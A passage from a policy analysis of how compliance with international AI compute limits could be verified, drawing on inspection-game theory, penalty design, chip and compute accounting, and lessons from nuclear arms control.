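Kaplow and Shavell's more general model, which is more useful for compute certificates, covers several violations of different seriousness and finds that the authority should examine people who report no violation more often than those who admit one. Suppose a developer who admits an overrun pays a reduced penalty of $1 billion for a small one or $2 billion for a large one, and a developer caught lying pays $8 billion in total. The best examination rates are then 25 per cent for developers who report no overrun, about 14 per cent for those who admit a small one and zero for those who admit a large one, since they have no worse violation to hide.

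The 14 per cent chance stops a developer from admitting to a small overrun to hide a large one, as some companies may have done with environmental violations under the EPA's Audit Policy. A developer that did this would pay $1 billion at once and face a one-in-seven chance of paying $7 billion more, which again averages $2 billion in total.

The basic model also assumes that the largest possible fine is at least as large as the harm. Kaplow and Shavell needed this assumption to rule out cases where the authority should examine everyone. Supporters of compute limits fear harm far greater than any company could pay for. If they are right and examinations are cheap enough, checking every clean certificate can be optimal under the same theory. An authority could feasibly do this for a few large developers.

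### How often an inspector must check

Kaplow and Shavell assume that the authority carries out the examinations it has planned. In an inspection game, the inspector also responds to incentives. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys these models, which began with arms control in the 1960s. It treats inspection as a statistical test in which the inspected party can manipulate the data.

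Avenhaus's simplest case is the Munich transport system. A passenger who thinks only of money is indifferent between buying a ticket and travelling without one when the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine. With a €3 fare and a €60 fine, that means a check on one trip in 20. For a $2 billion gain and an $8 billion fine, the same rule gives a 25 per cent chance of a check, provided a check always finds the violation.

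In the model, some passengers still cheat at this rate of checking. If everyone paid, the inspectors would cost money and collect no fines, so the company would cut the checks and some passengers would stop paying. The two sides settle at a level of cheating where the fines just cover the cost of checking. Avenhaus found that Munich's rate of checks was roughly right, yet the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and avoided them. An AI developer that could predict its inspections would have the same advantage.

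Larger fines can lead to fewer checks. If the authority decides case by case whether a check is worth its cost, doubling the fine from $8 billion to $16 billion halves the checking rate. Violations stay just as common, because their frequency depends on what a check costs the authority and what it gains from finding a violation. (Munich is an exception, since the company keeps the fines.) Game theorists call this the paradox of penalties, and *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies it to training one AI model while another audits it.

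The authority can escape the paradox by publicly committing to a rate of inspection and keeping to that rate even when inspections find nothing. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector who has a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period and announces the odds of a visit at each stage. The inspected party then behaves legally as long as any visits remain.

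That condition matters. Suppose an inspector has one visit for four quarters, and a developer caught breaking the limit loses three times what it hoped to gain. Von Stengel's formula gives each of the first three quarters a one-in-seven chance of the visit and the last quarter a four-in-seven chance. The developer can wait for the inspector to leave and then break the limit without risk. It can do this whenever the visit comes before the last quarter, which happens three times in seven.

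In this model, an inspector can detect a violation only in the quarter when it happens. Real training leaves records, so a later visit may uncover the violation if the records are genuine. An authority could also avoid telling developers how many visits remain.

### What a signature adds

An authority can fine a developer for exceeding a limit whether or not anyone has signed a certificate. If someone has, a false certificate can be a separate offence. A developer that exceeds the limit by 2 per cent because of a counting error has broken the rule, but an officer who certifies the total knowing it is wrong may have committed fraud. A heavier penalty for knowingly false certification therefore punishes deceit without also punishing every honest error.

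It can also separate the officer's interests from the company's. Suppose the chief executive owns 2 per cent of the developer. With a 25 per cent chance of a $1.5 billion fine, the company expects to gain about $1.6 billion from the violation, and the chief executive's share is about $32 million. If half the detected cases end in a prison sentence, the chief executive has a one-in-eight chance of going to prison. Refusing to sign is the better choice for anyone who would pay more than about $260 million to avoid the sentence, which probably includes most people who have that much money.

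Personal liability can deter a false certificate when the company's fine is too small, because a company can compensate an executive for a fine but can't serve the executive's prison sentence. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the threat of prison for false reports lets the authority examine fewer people, and nobody goes to prison because every violator confesses.

The effect depends on who signs. A founder who owned 20 per cent of the company would have ten times as much to gain. The chance of conviction may also be well below half, as the acquittal of the Boeing pilot suggests.

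Liability can make a later correction harder too. If an executive signs in good faith and then learns that the total was wrong, correcting it may look like admitting fraud, even though staying silent could turn the mistake into fraud. A discount for the company alone doesn't protect an executive who corrects the figure promptly, so the executive needs separate protection. Angelucci and Han, in a paper on corporate crime, note that reporting schemes for companies often protect the employees involved, but that few schemes exist for employees who come forward themselves. A compute agreement should have both kinds of scheme, since letting engineers safely report first also raises the chance of detection.

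### A lead too valuable to fine

If a developer expected the prohibited model to be worth $50 billion and had a 25 per cent chance of being caught, only a penalty of more than $200 billion would deter it. That is four years' turnover for the company in the example. Kaplow and Shavell cap the fine at the violator's wealth, and bankruptcy imposes a similar cap in practice. Even the largest possible fine may not deter a company that expects to fail without the model.

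*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers countries that agree to pause AI development. If one is caught secretly continuing, its rival resumes too. In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2 and an open race 1.0. A 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to remove the temptation to cheat, because the expected value of cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as restraint. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time, and reducing that to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring. Gan chose the values for illustration, so the 32 per cent isn't an estimate for any real agreement.

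Detection also has to come early enough for the other side to respond. *Timely inspection and deterrence* calls the longest acceptable delay the critical time. In Gan's example, the weaker country would need 12 months to catch up if it began cheating at the start of the pause, but less than six months if it began two years later, because both countries keep accumulating chips. If the two countries are equally capable and any secret advance is immediately decisive, no amount of monitoring deters cheating.

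To deter cheating, the threatened response must also be credible. In one case Gan considers, an open race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leading country would then rather stay paused than respond to cheating, so detection wouldn't deter its rival. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

### A government that shields its developer

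The deterrence condition assumes that detection leads to punishment. If the government would punish its leading developer in only half the cases that came to light, the penalty in the first example would have to be $16 billion instead of $8 billion. If it would never punish the developer, the size of the penalty wouldn't matter. Personal liability would also fail, because the same government decides whether to prosecute.

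Other countries would then have to provide the deterrent. Koopmanschap and Barten analyze detection but not how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the limit at home. A foreign government might not even learn of a violation if the developer's own government discovered it and kept it quiet.

### Unknown detection rates and honest mistakes

A developer acts on its own estimate of the chance of detection. If the real chance is 25 per cent but the developer thinks it is 10 per cent, it will treat an $8 billion penalty as an expected loss of $800 million instead of $2 billion. The authority may not know the real chance either, because it cannot count the violations it misses. Kaplow and Shavell add that some violators know from their own circumstances that detection is unlikely. A developer with a well-hidden cluster, for example, would have good reason to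 assume that its chance of being caught is below average.

Inspectors weaken deterrence both when they miss violators and when they wrongly condemn compliant developers. Suppose examinations miss 20 per cent of violators and wrongly condemn 5 per cent of compliant developers. At a 25 per cent examination rate and an $8 billion fine, a violator expects to pay $1.6 billion and a compliant developer $0.1 billion. Complying therefore saves only $1.5 billion, which is less than the $2 billion gain from violating the limit. To deter violations, the fine would have to rise to about $10.7 billion, and compliant developers would sometimes have to pay it.

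Compliant developers could even be the only ones who pay this penalty. Kaplow and Shavell point out that if every violator confesses, everyone punished for a false report is innocent. Some violators won't confess, but *Inspector Leadership*, a book chapter on inspection games, notes that inspected parties obey the rules in the vast majority of cases. If 99 per cent of developers comply, the error rates above would lead the authority to condemn about six compliant developers for every violator. The authority should therefore confirm a finding before it imposes a penalty of this size, and should reserve fraud charges for people who knew that the certificate was false.

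## What independent verification adds and where it falls short

A penalty deters a false certificate only if someone is likely to detect the violation, and a developer that holds all the evidence has a lot of influence over whether anyone does. Independent verification reduces this influence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper from July 2025, sets out how inspectors could check rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. It draws on 18 expert interviews but had not been formally peer reviewed when it was published.

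The paper separates checking declared uses of compute from searching for undeclared ones and divides each task in two, which gives four checks for a compute limit.

| Check | What the developer's certificate can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| The declared runs happened as described | A list of the code, data, logs and saved copies that an inspector can test | That these records are genuine |
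| Those runs stayed under the limit | A calculation that anyone can repeat from the same figures | The figures themselves |
| The declared chips did no other large run | A reconciliation of chip-hours with jobs | That the label on each job is true |
| There are no undeclared chips | A signed list of owned and rented chips, which can make an omission an offence | That the list is complete |

A certificate is most useful for the declared runs, because it gives the inspector a precise claim to test. For undeclared chips it adds little beyond legal liability. Small violations could also pass the checks individually but add up to a large one. The paper therefore suggests a buffer, such as having inspectors look for anything above half the prohibited amount.

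### Counting the chips

Inspectors can start by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered this ready for immediate use if governments granted access. Most of the other methods they examined needed years of research first.

Inspectors can detect a large diversion of chips by checking a small random sample of the register, but small diversions take many more checks. Suppose a developer has declared 10,000 chips and 500 of them are missing. If inspectors look for 45 randomly chosen serial numbers, they have a 90 per cent chance of discovering at least one gap (1 − 0.95⁴⁵). If only ten chips are missing, they need to look for about 2,050 for the same chance.

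Chips could also report their own location by answering messages from servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. This would spare inspectors many visits, but the chip has to protect the secret key with which it signs its answers, and Scher and Thiergart thought that would probably require better security than chips had at the time.

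A chip register is easier to complete if inspectors can compare it with factory shipments. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists that doesn't represent the UN's position, puts the Taiwanese company TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90 per cent.

The brief describes a check that cloud providers could make on rented chips. A developer would notify its government or an international body before a large run, and the provider would confirm the notification before releasing the chips, much as airlines already check passenger lists. The provider's records are better evidence than the developer's logs because they come from outside the developer. They are less independent when the provider has a stake in the result, and some of the largest cloud companies, such as Google, also train their own models.

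### Accounting for the hours

Once inspectors know how many chips a developer has, they know how much computation was possible. They then verify as many entries in the developer's job logs as they can, and the developer has to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting.

How much the inspectors must verify depends on how close the developer came to the limit. The developer in the earlier example had 10,000 H100 chips, which provided 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, and it trained a model with 9.06×10²⁴ FLOP under a limit of 10²⁵. At 40 per cent utilisation, training a second model from scratch up to the limit would take about 7 million chip-hours, so inspectors could rule that out by verifying a little over two-thirds of the chip-hours. But another 0.66 million chip-hours of training would push the declared model over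 the limit, and ruling that out would require verifying about 97 per cent. If the model's training had stopped at 5×10²⁴ FLOP, verifying 84 per cent would have been enough.

Inspectors can verify a training run by repeating randomly chosen parts of it from saved copies of the model and comparing each result with the next saved copy. They look for a close match, not an exact one, because chips introduce small numerical differences.

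If the run consists of 1,000 stretches and 5 per cent of them have false records, repeating 45 stretches chosen at random gives about a 90 per cent chance of including one with a false record. For the main run in the example, that would take about 240,000 chip-hours, or ten days on 1,000 chips. Recognising a false record is harder than sampling one, and the RAND paper lists reliable tests for forged records as an open research problem.

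The developer also won't want to send its model and training data to a foreign inspector's computer. The paper proposes a small data centre that both sides can trust. The inspectors supply and operate the machines, while the developer's side guards the building and makes sure only the agreed result leaves it. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of shared infrastructure "a tall order".

**Network and power measurements.** Devices attached to the cables between chips could record a random sample of the data passing through, which inspectors would compare with the traffic the declared work should produce. Power meters provide a cruder check. If the chips draw more electricity than the declared work needs, or the work takes longer than it should, the chips may also have been doing something else.

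Engineers could add some of these devices to existing chips, although the most capable versions would require new hardware around the chips. Scher and Thiergart thought that one design, a secure processor beside each AI chip, could be ready for retrofitting after less than two years of development and testing. Power measurements give imprecise estimates of compute. For the example model, the 10.4 per cent median error in *FLOP around and find out* is 0.94×10²⁴ FLOP, which equals the gap between the model's total and the limit. Such an estimate could expose a large undeclared run but couldn't confirm compliance by a narrow margin.

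Scher and Thiergart also favour a measure that restricts chips instead of observing them. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a big model together. The measure requires physical access to the data centre but no access to the developer's code.

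With **on-chip attestation**, the chip itself could sign a record of the code, data and model it used. This would be the most direct evidence, since the other methods infer the chip's activity from outside. It depends on secure boot, a feature that makes a chip start only with approved software. An early open-source version of such signed records exists. The UK's AI Security Institute has worked with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined on a pilot that ran safety tests on a model without revealing either side's secrets to the other. The pilot dealt with safety tests, so it provides little evidence about counting FLOP.

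The RAND paper doubts that current chips are secure enough to provide reliable evidence of their owners' violations. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant security features, and engineers often can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. According to the UN board, experts disagree about whether hardware methods could work between rival states at all. The most optimistic expect production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic consider it impossible.

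### Looking for what nobody declared

All these methods apply only to chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as limits become stricter. They report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but located facilities containing only 15 per cent of the chips. Epoch was looking for large sites in public sources, so a government with legal powers should do better.

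Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test, an automated classifier recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100 chips need, and missed all four below that. This is a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Satellites alone could probably reveal a single site big enough to exceed the loosest proposed cap, but not one just big enough to exceed the strictest. At 40 per cent utilisation, one H100 performs about 1.25×10²² FLOP in a year, so a site would need about 80,000 of them to reach 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, 800 to reach 10²⁵ and 80 to reach 10²⁴.

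Employees can reveal, as whistleblowers or in interviews, things that satellites cannot detect, such as a hidden cluster or a false label on a computing job. Scher (2026) writes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering are probably the best ways to discover covert projects. The paper concerns bans on research rather than compute limits, but the same people would know about both. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial offences between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. At the same rates, the reward on a $1.5 billion fine for exceeding a compute limit would be at least $150 million.

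A violation is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. If 50 employees know and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 92 per cent. With five employees, it is 23 per cent. Real employees influence one another, so their decisions would not be independent, and some would be loyal to the project or afraid of their government. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. He also expects AI systems to take over much of the research, which would leave fewer people to report a violation.

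Inspectors can also interview staff, as they already have the right to do at facilities covered by the Chemical Weapons Convention. Interviewing people separately may expose contradictions between their accounts. Lie detectors add little, since scientists haven't established that they are reliable for screening. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start now, but nobody knows how often they would succeed against a determined government.

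### The record of nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same division between declared and undeclared activity for half a century. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how well they have handled it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the accounts on site.

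The agreements that the IAEA introduced in the early 1970s concentrated on declared facilities. As far as Baker could establish, no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under these safeguards. In North Korea, the first inspections revealed that the government had processed more plutonium than it claimed. But while such agreements were in force, Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all pursued nuclear weapons through secret facilities that the inspections did not reveal, and Iraq nearly succeeded.

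The Iraqi case persuaded governments to strengthen the system. Since the late 1990s, many countries have accepted an Additional Protocol, which requires them to report more sites and lets inspectors visit a much wider range of places, generally with 24 hours' notice. Baker found no known major failure under these stronger agreements or under the three treaties between Washington and Moscow that relied on extensive inspections, although in one case the United States accused Russia of secretly developing a banned missile.

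The failures of nuclear inspection are the more useful evidence for AI. Inspectors missed the secret facilities because negotiators had designed the system around declared ones, partly because they believed intelligence agencies would find the rest. Despite the differences between uranium and chips, an authority that examined only the runs and chips in developers' certificates would also miss any that developers left out.

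The successes are harder to interpret because the stronger system, under the Additional Protocols, is what Baker calls "nearly untested" against secret weapons work. Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapon while applying a protocol. Inspectors found traces of uranium at three undeclared sites there, at least some of them after tips from other governments. Countries with something to hide may also be less willing to accept a protocol. The record can't include programmes that are still secret, though Baker points out that later governments have often revealed such programmes.

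Inspectors of AI training would also lack some of the advantages that nuclear inspectors have. A swab can pick up uranium particles long after the material was handled, but a finished calculation leaves no comparable trace on a chip. The IAEA typically inspects nuclear material every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn it into a weapon. The example model's main run lasted 37 days, so only monthly inspections would give inspectors a chance to intervene before it finished.

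### The strict case

The draft superintelligence agreement by Scher and colleagues tries to avoid the blind spot by bringing nearly all AI chips under supervision. It would require advance approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²² FLOP and ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and both rules depend on that supervision.

Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take roughly five years of continuous running to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would have continuous physical access at first, and could reduce it once chips had reliable tamper-resistant monitoring.

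Koopmanschap and Barten explain that, under the draft, operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify, and inspectors would confirm that the chips stayed off. This needs no new technology, but its cost could be enormous if it idled a large share of the world's data centres. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would burden industry and give up the American lead in AI, and that inspections could leak sensitive information, but they consider these drawbacks preferable to a risk of human extinction.

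In this system, a developer's certificate would be little more than part of an application, mostly because the cap is so low. If the cap were 10²⁷ FLOP, governments could leave small clusters alone and concentrate their inspectors on a few hundred large sites, where a certificate would save them more work.

### Whether verification could start now

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rated how well states could verify different kinds of AI agreement. The rating for rules on computation in data centres was "No" for an agreement that began immediately and "Yes" after five years of serious effort. States would use that time to develop and install monitoring hardware and to build at least one data centre that both sides had verified.

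Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about an early start, because inspectors with enough physical access can often do without the missing technology. The two reports disagree less than this suggests, because they start from different assumptions. Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic ones, such as that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty may have to cover, while Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will. A reasonable reading of both is that rivals can't yet verify a compute limit on terms they would be likely to accept. A national regulator could begin sooner with domestic companies, since it can order them to admit inspectors.

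Inspections should be affordable, though new hardware could cost much more. The IAEA's verification budget in 2022 was about $150 million, while training GPT-4 cost at least $100 million. Baker roughly calculates that direct inspections of large-scale AI development would cost about the same as those that states already accept for nuclear material, or less.

### Secrets, and how better monitoring can prevent agreement

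Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that better monitoring can make an AI agreement harder to reach, using the negotiations over a nuclear test ban as an example. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which inspectors would have had to check.

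To check a training total, an inspector may ask for chip numbers, utilisation, network traffic and details of the work itself. The same information can reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its computers, which sites do military work and how a leading company trains its models. Better analysis software reveals more about compliance, but also more of these secrets. The inspected country responds by restricting what it hands over, which leaves doubts. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use those doubts to demand stricter proof, which requires still more access.

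Daley proposes designing monitoring so that information about compliance can be separated from everything else and the inspected country can confirm what the inspectors collected and kept. He calls this "filterability" and admits that nobody knows whether it can work against a hostile state. He also wants scientists from both sides to test methods together before negotiating positions become fixed.

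His argument rests on history and reasoning, not on a measured case from AI, and parts of the nuclear record count against it. Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Their inspectors worked under escort and examined missiles whose warheads stayed under covers. By its own account, the IAEA has had no substantiated leak of safeguards information since 1970. But a leak could do more damage in AI because, unlike an inspector who learns where a missile is, a thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product.

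The problem Daley describes is worst when compliance depends on a narrow margin. An inspector who has to account for 97 per cent of a developer's chip-hours needs to see almost everything. A rule that made developers stop well below the limit would let inspectors use coarser measurements, which reveal less.

### The case for beginning with self-certification

The UN board's brief says that self-reporting by developers doesn't replace outside oversight. It also says that an incremental approach would have to begin with self-reporting, tamper-resistant records or both, because the more sophisticated on-chip methods are still a few years away. Together, these points suggest the best argument for self-certification, which is that a government could require certificates next month and that every method of checking declared activity needs a declaration first.

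Early certificates could also become more useful later. If a developer has to preserve its logs and saved models and publish hashes of them, an inspector with better tools could re-run part of the training in 2030. A chief executive who signs in 2027 would have to consider that possibility. A later check can't undo a violation, but it raises the chance of detecting one committed before the inspectorate exists.

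The history of arms control also supports starting small. According to Baker, all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA inspected only research reactors before it covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. At each step, governments learned how inspectors used their access.

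An agreement could start even more modestly, with advance notice instead of a cap. Daley considers having the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. Both could keep building larger models, but neither would surprise the other. As with any threshold, a developer would have less reason to lie than under a limit.

A company could make its certificate somewhat better at almost no extra cost. Scher describes a statement signed by at least five employees from different parts of a company, each confirming that no prohibited work is under way. To hide a violation, the company would then need more people to lie or to remain unaware of it. He still judges that such statements would be "ineffective against a highly competent adversary".

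Self-certification could become permanent even if it is meant to be temporary. About 25 years passed between the first nuclear agreements that centred on declared sites and the protocols that addressed secret ones. The change came only because Iraq had nearly succeeded in building a nuclear weapon, and many countries still haven't accepted it. Self-certification is therefore a sensible first step only if the agreement already gives inspectors the right to see the records, count the chips and extend their checks as the methods improve. Without those powers, governments might treat the accumulating certificates as evidence that inspectors aren't needed.

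### Combining the three

The ratings in this comparison are judgements, and they assume a large developer operating close to a limit.

| | Self-certification | Audit paid for by the developer | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Depends on the company's honesty and care | Better, if the auditor sees genuine logs and can afford to displease the client | Best, once inspectors can re-run parts of the training |
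| Completeness | Weak | Weak outside the records the company opens | Good for known chips and large sites, weak for small hidden ones |
| Speed | Available now, with a result within days | Available now, with a result in weeks or months | Inspections can start now; much of the hardware is years away |
| Cost | Low | Moderate | Moderate for inspections, potentially very high for new hardware |
| Protection of secrets | Best | Good, under a confidentiality contract | Weakest until both sides trust the equipment |
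| Credibility to a rival state | Very low | Low, especially if the auditor is from the developer's country | Highest, if the rival helps choose the inspectors and equipment |

No method in the table is best in every row, so an agreement should use each one for what it does well. Suppose the developer in the example plans another model under the limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. Its internal review group approves the plan, and the developer declares it to an international inspectorate that already has a register of the developer's chips. If the developer wants to rent more chips, the cloud provider releases them only after the inspectorate confirms the declaration.

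Inspectors work at the data centre while the model trains, as US regulators have worked on site at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. They compare the chips with the register and read any network and power monitors that both sides have approved. When training ends, the chief executive signs the certificate. An auditor then checks the formula, the suppliers' figures and the invoices for rented chips. The inspectorate should choose and pay this auditor, because this greatly reduced false reports in the Gujarat trial. The inspectorate also re-runs a random sample of the training.

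Nobody in this chain looks for a cluster in another country. Finding one still depends on chip tracking, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Whistleblowers need a way to reach the inspectorate without going through the company or its government, and rival states would also have to share some of their intelligence with the inspectorate, as they do with the IAEA.

If the results conflict, the inspectorate needs options between ignoring the problem and declaring a violation. The RAND paper proposes a sequence of steps: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, and a temporary pause of the chips concerned. In the example, the 0.8 million unexplained chip-hours would justify the first two at once.

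The agreement should also set dates. Certificates, chip counts and whistleblower protection could begin when it takes effect, and re-running could follow as soon as a trusted data centre opens. If a country hasn't admitted inspectors by the agreed date, the others should stop accepting its developers' certificates.
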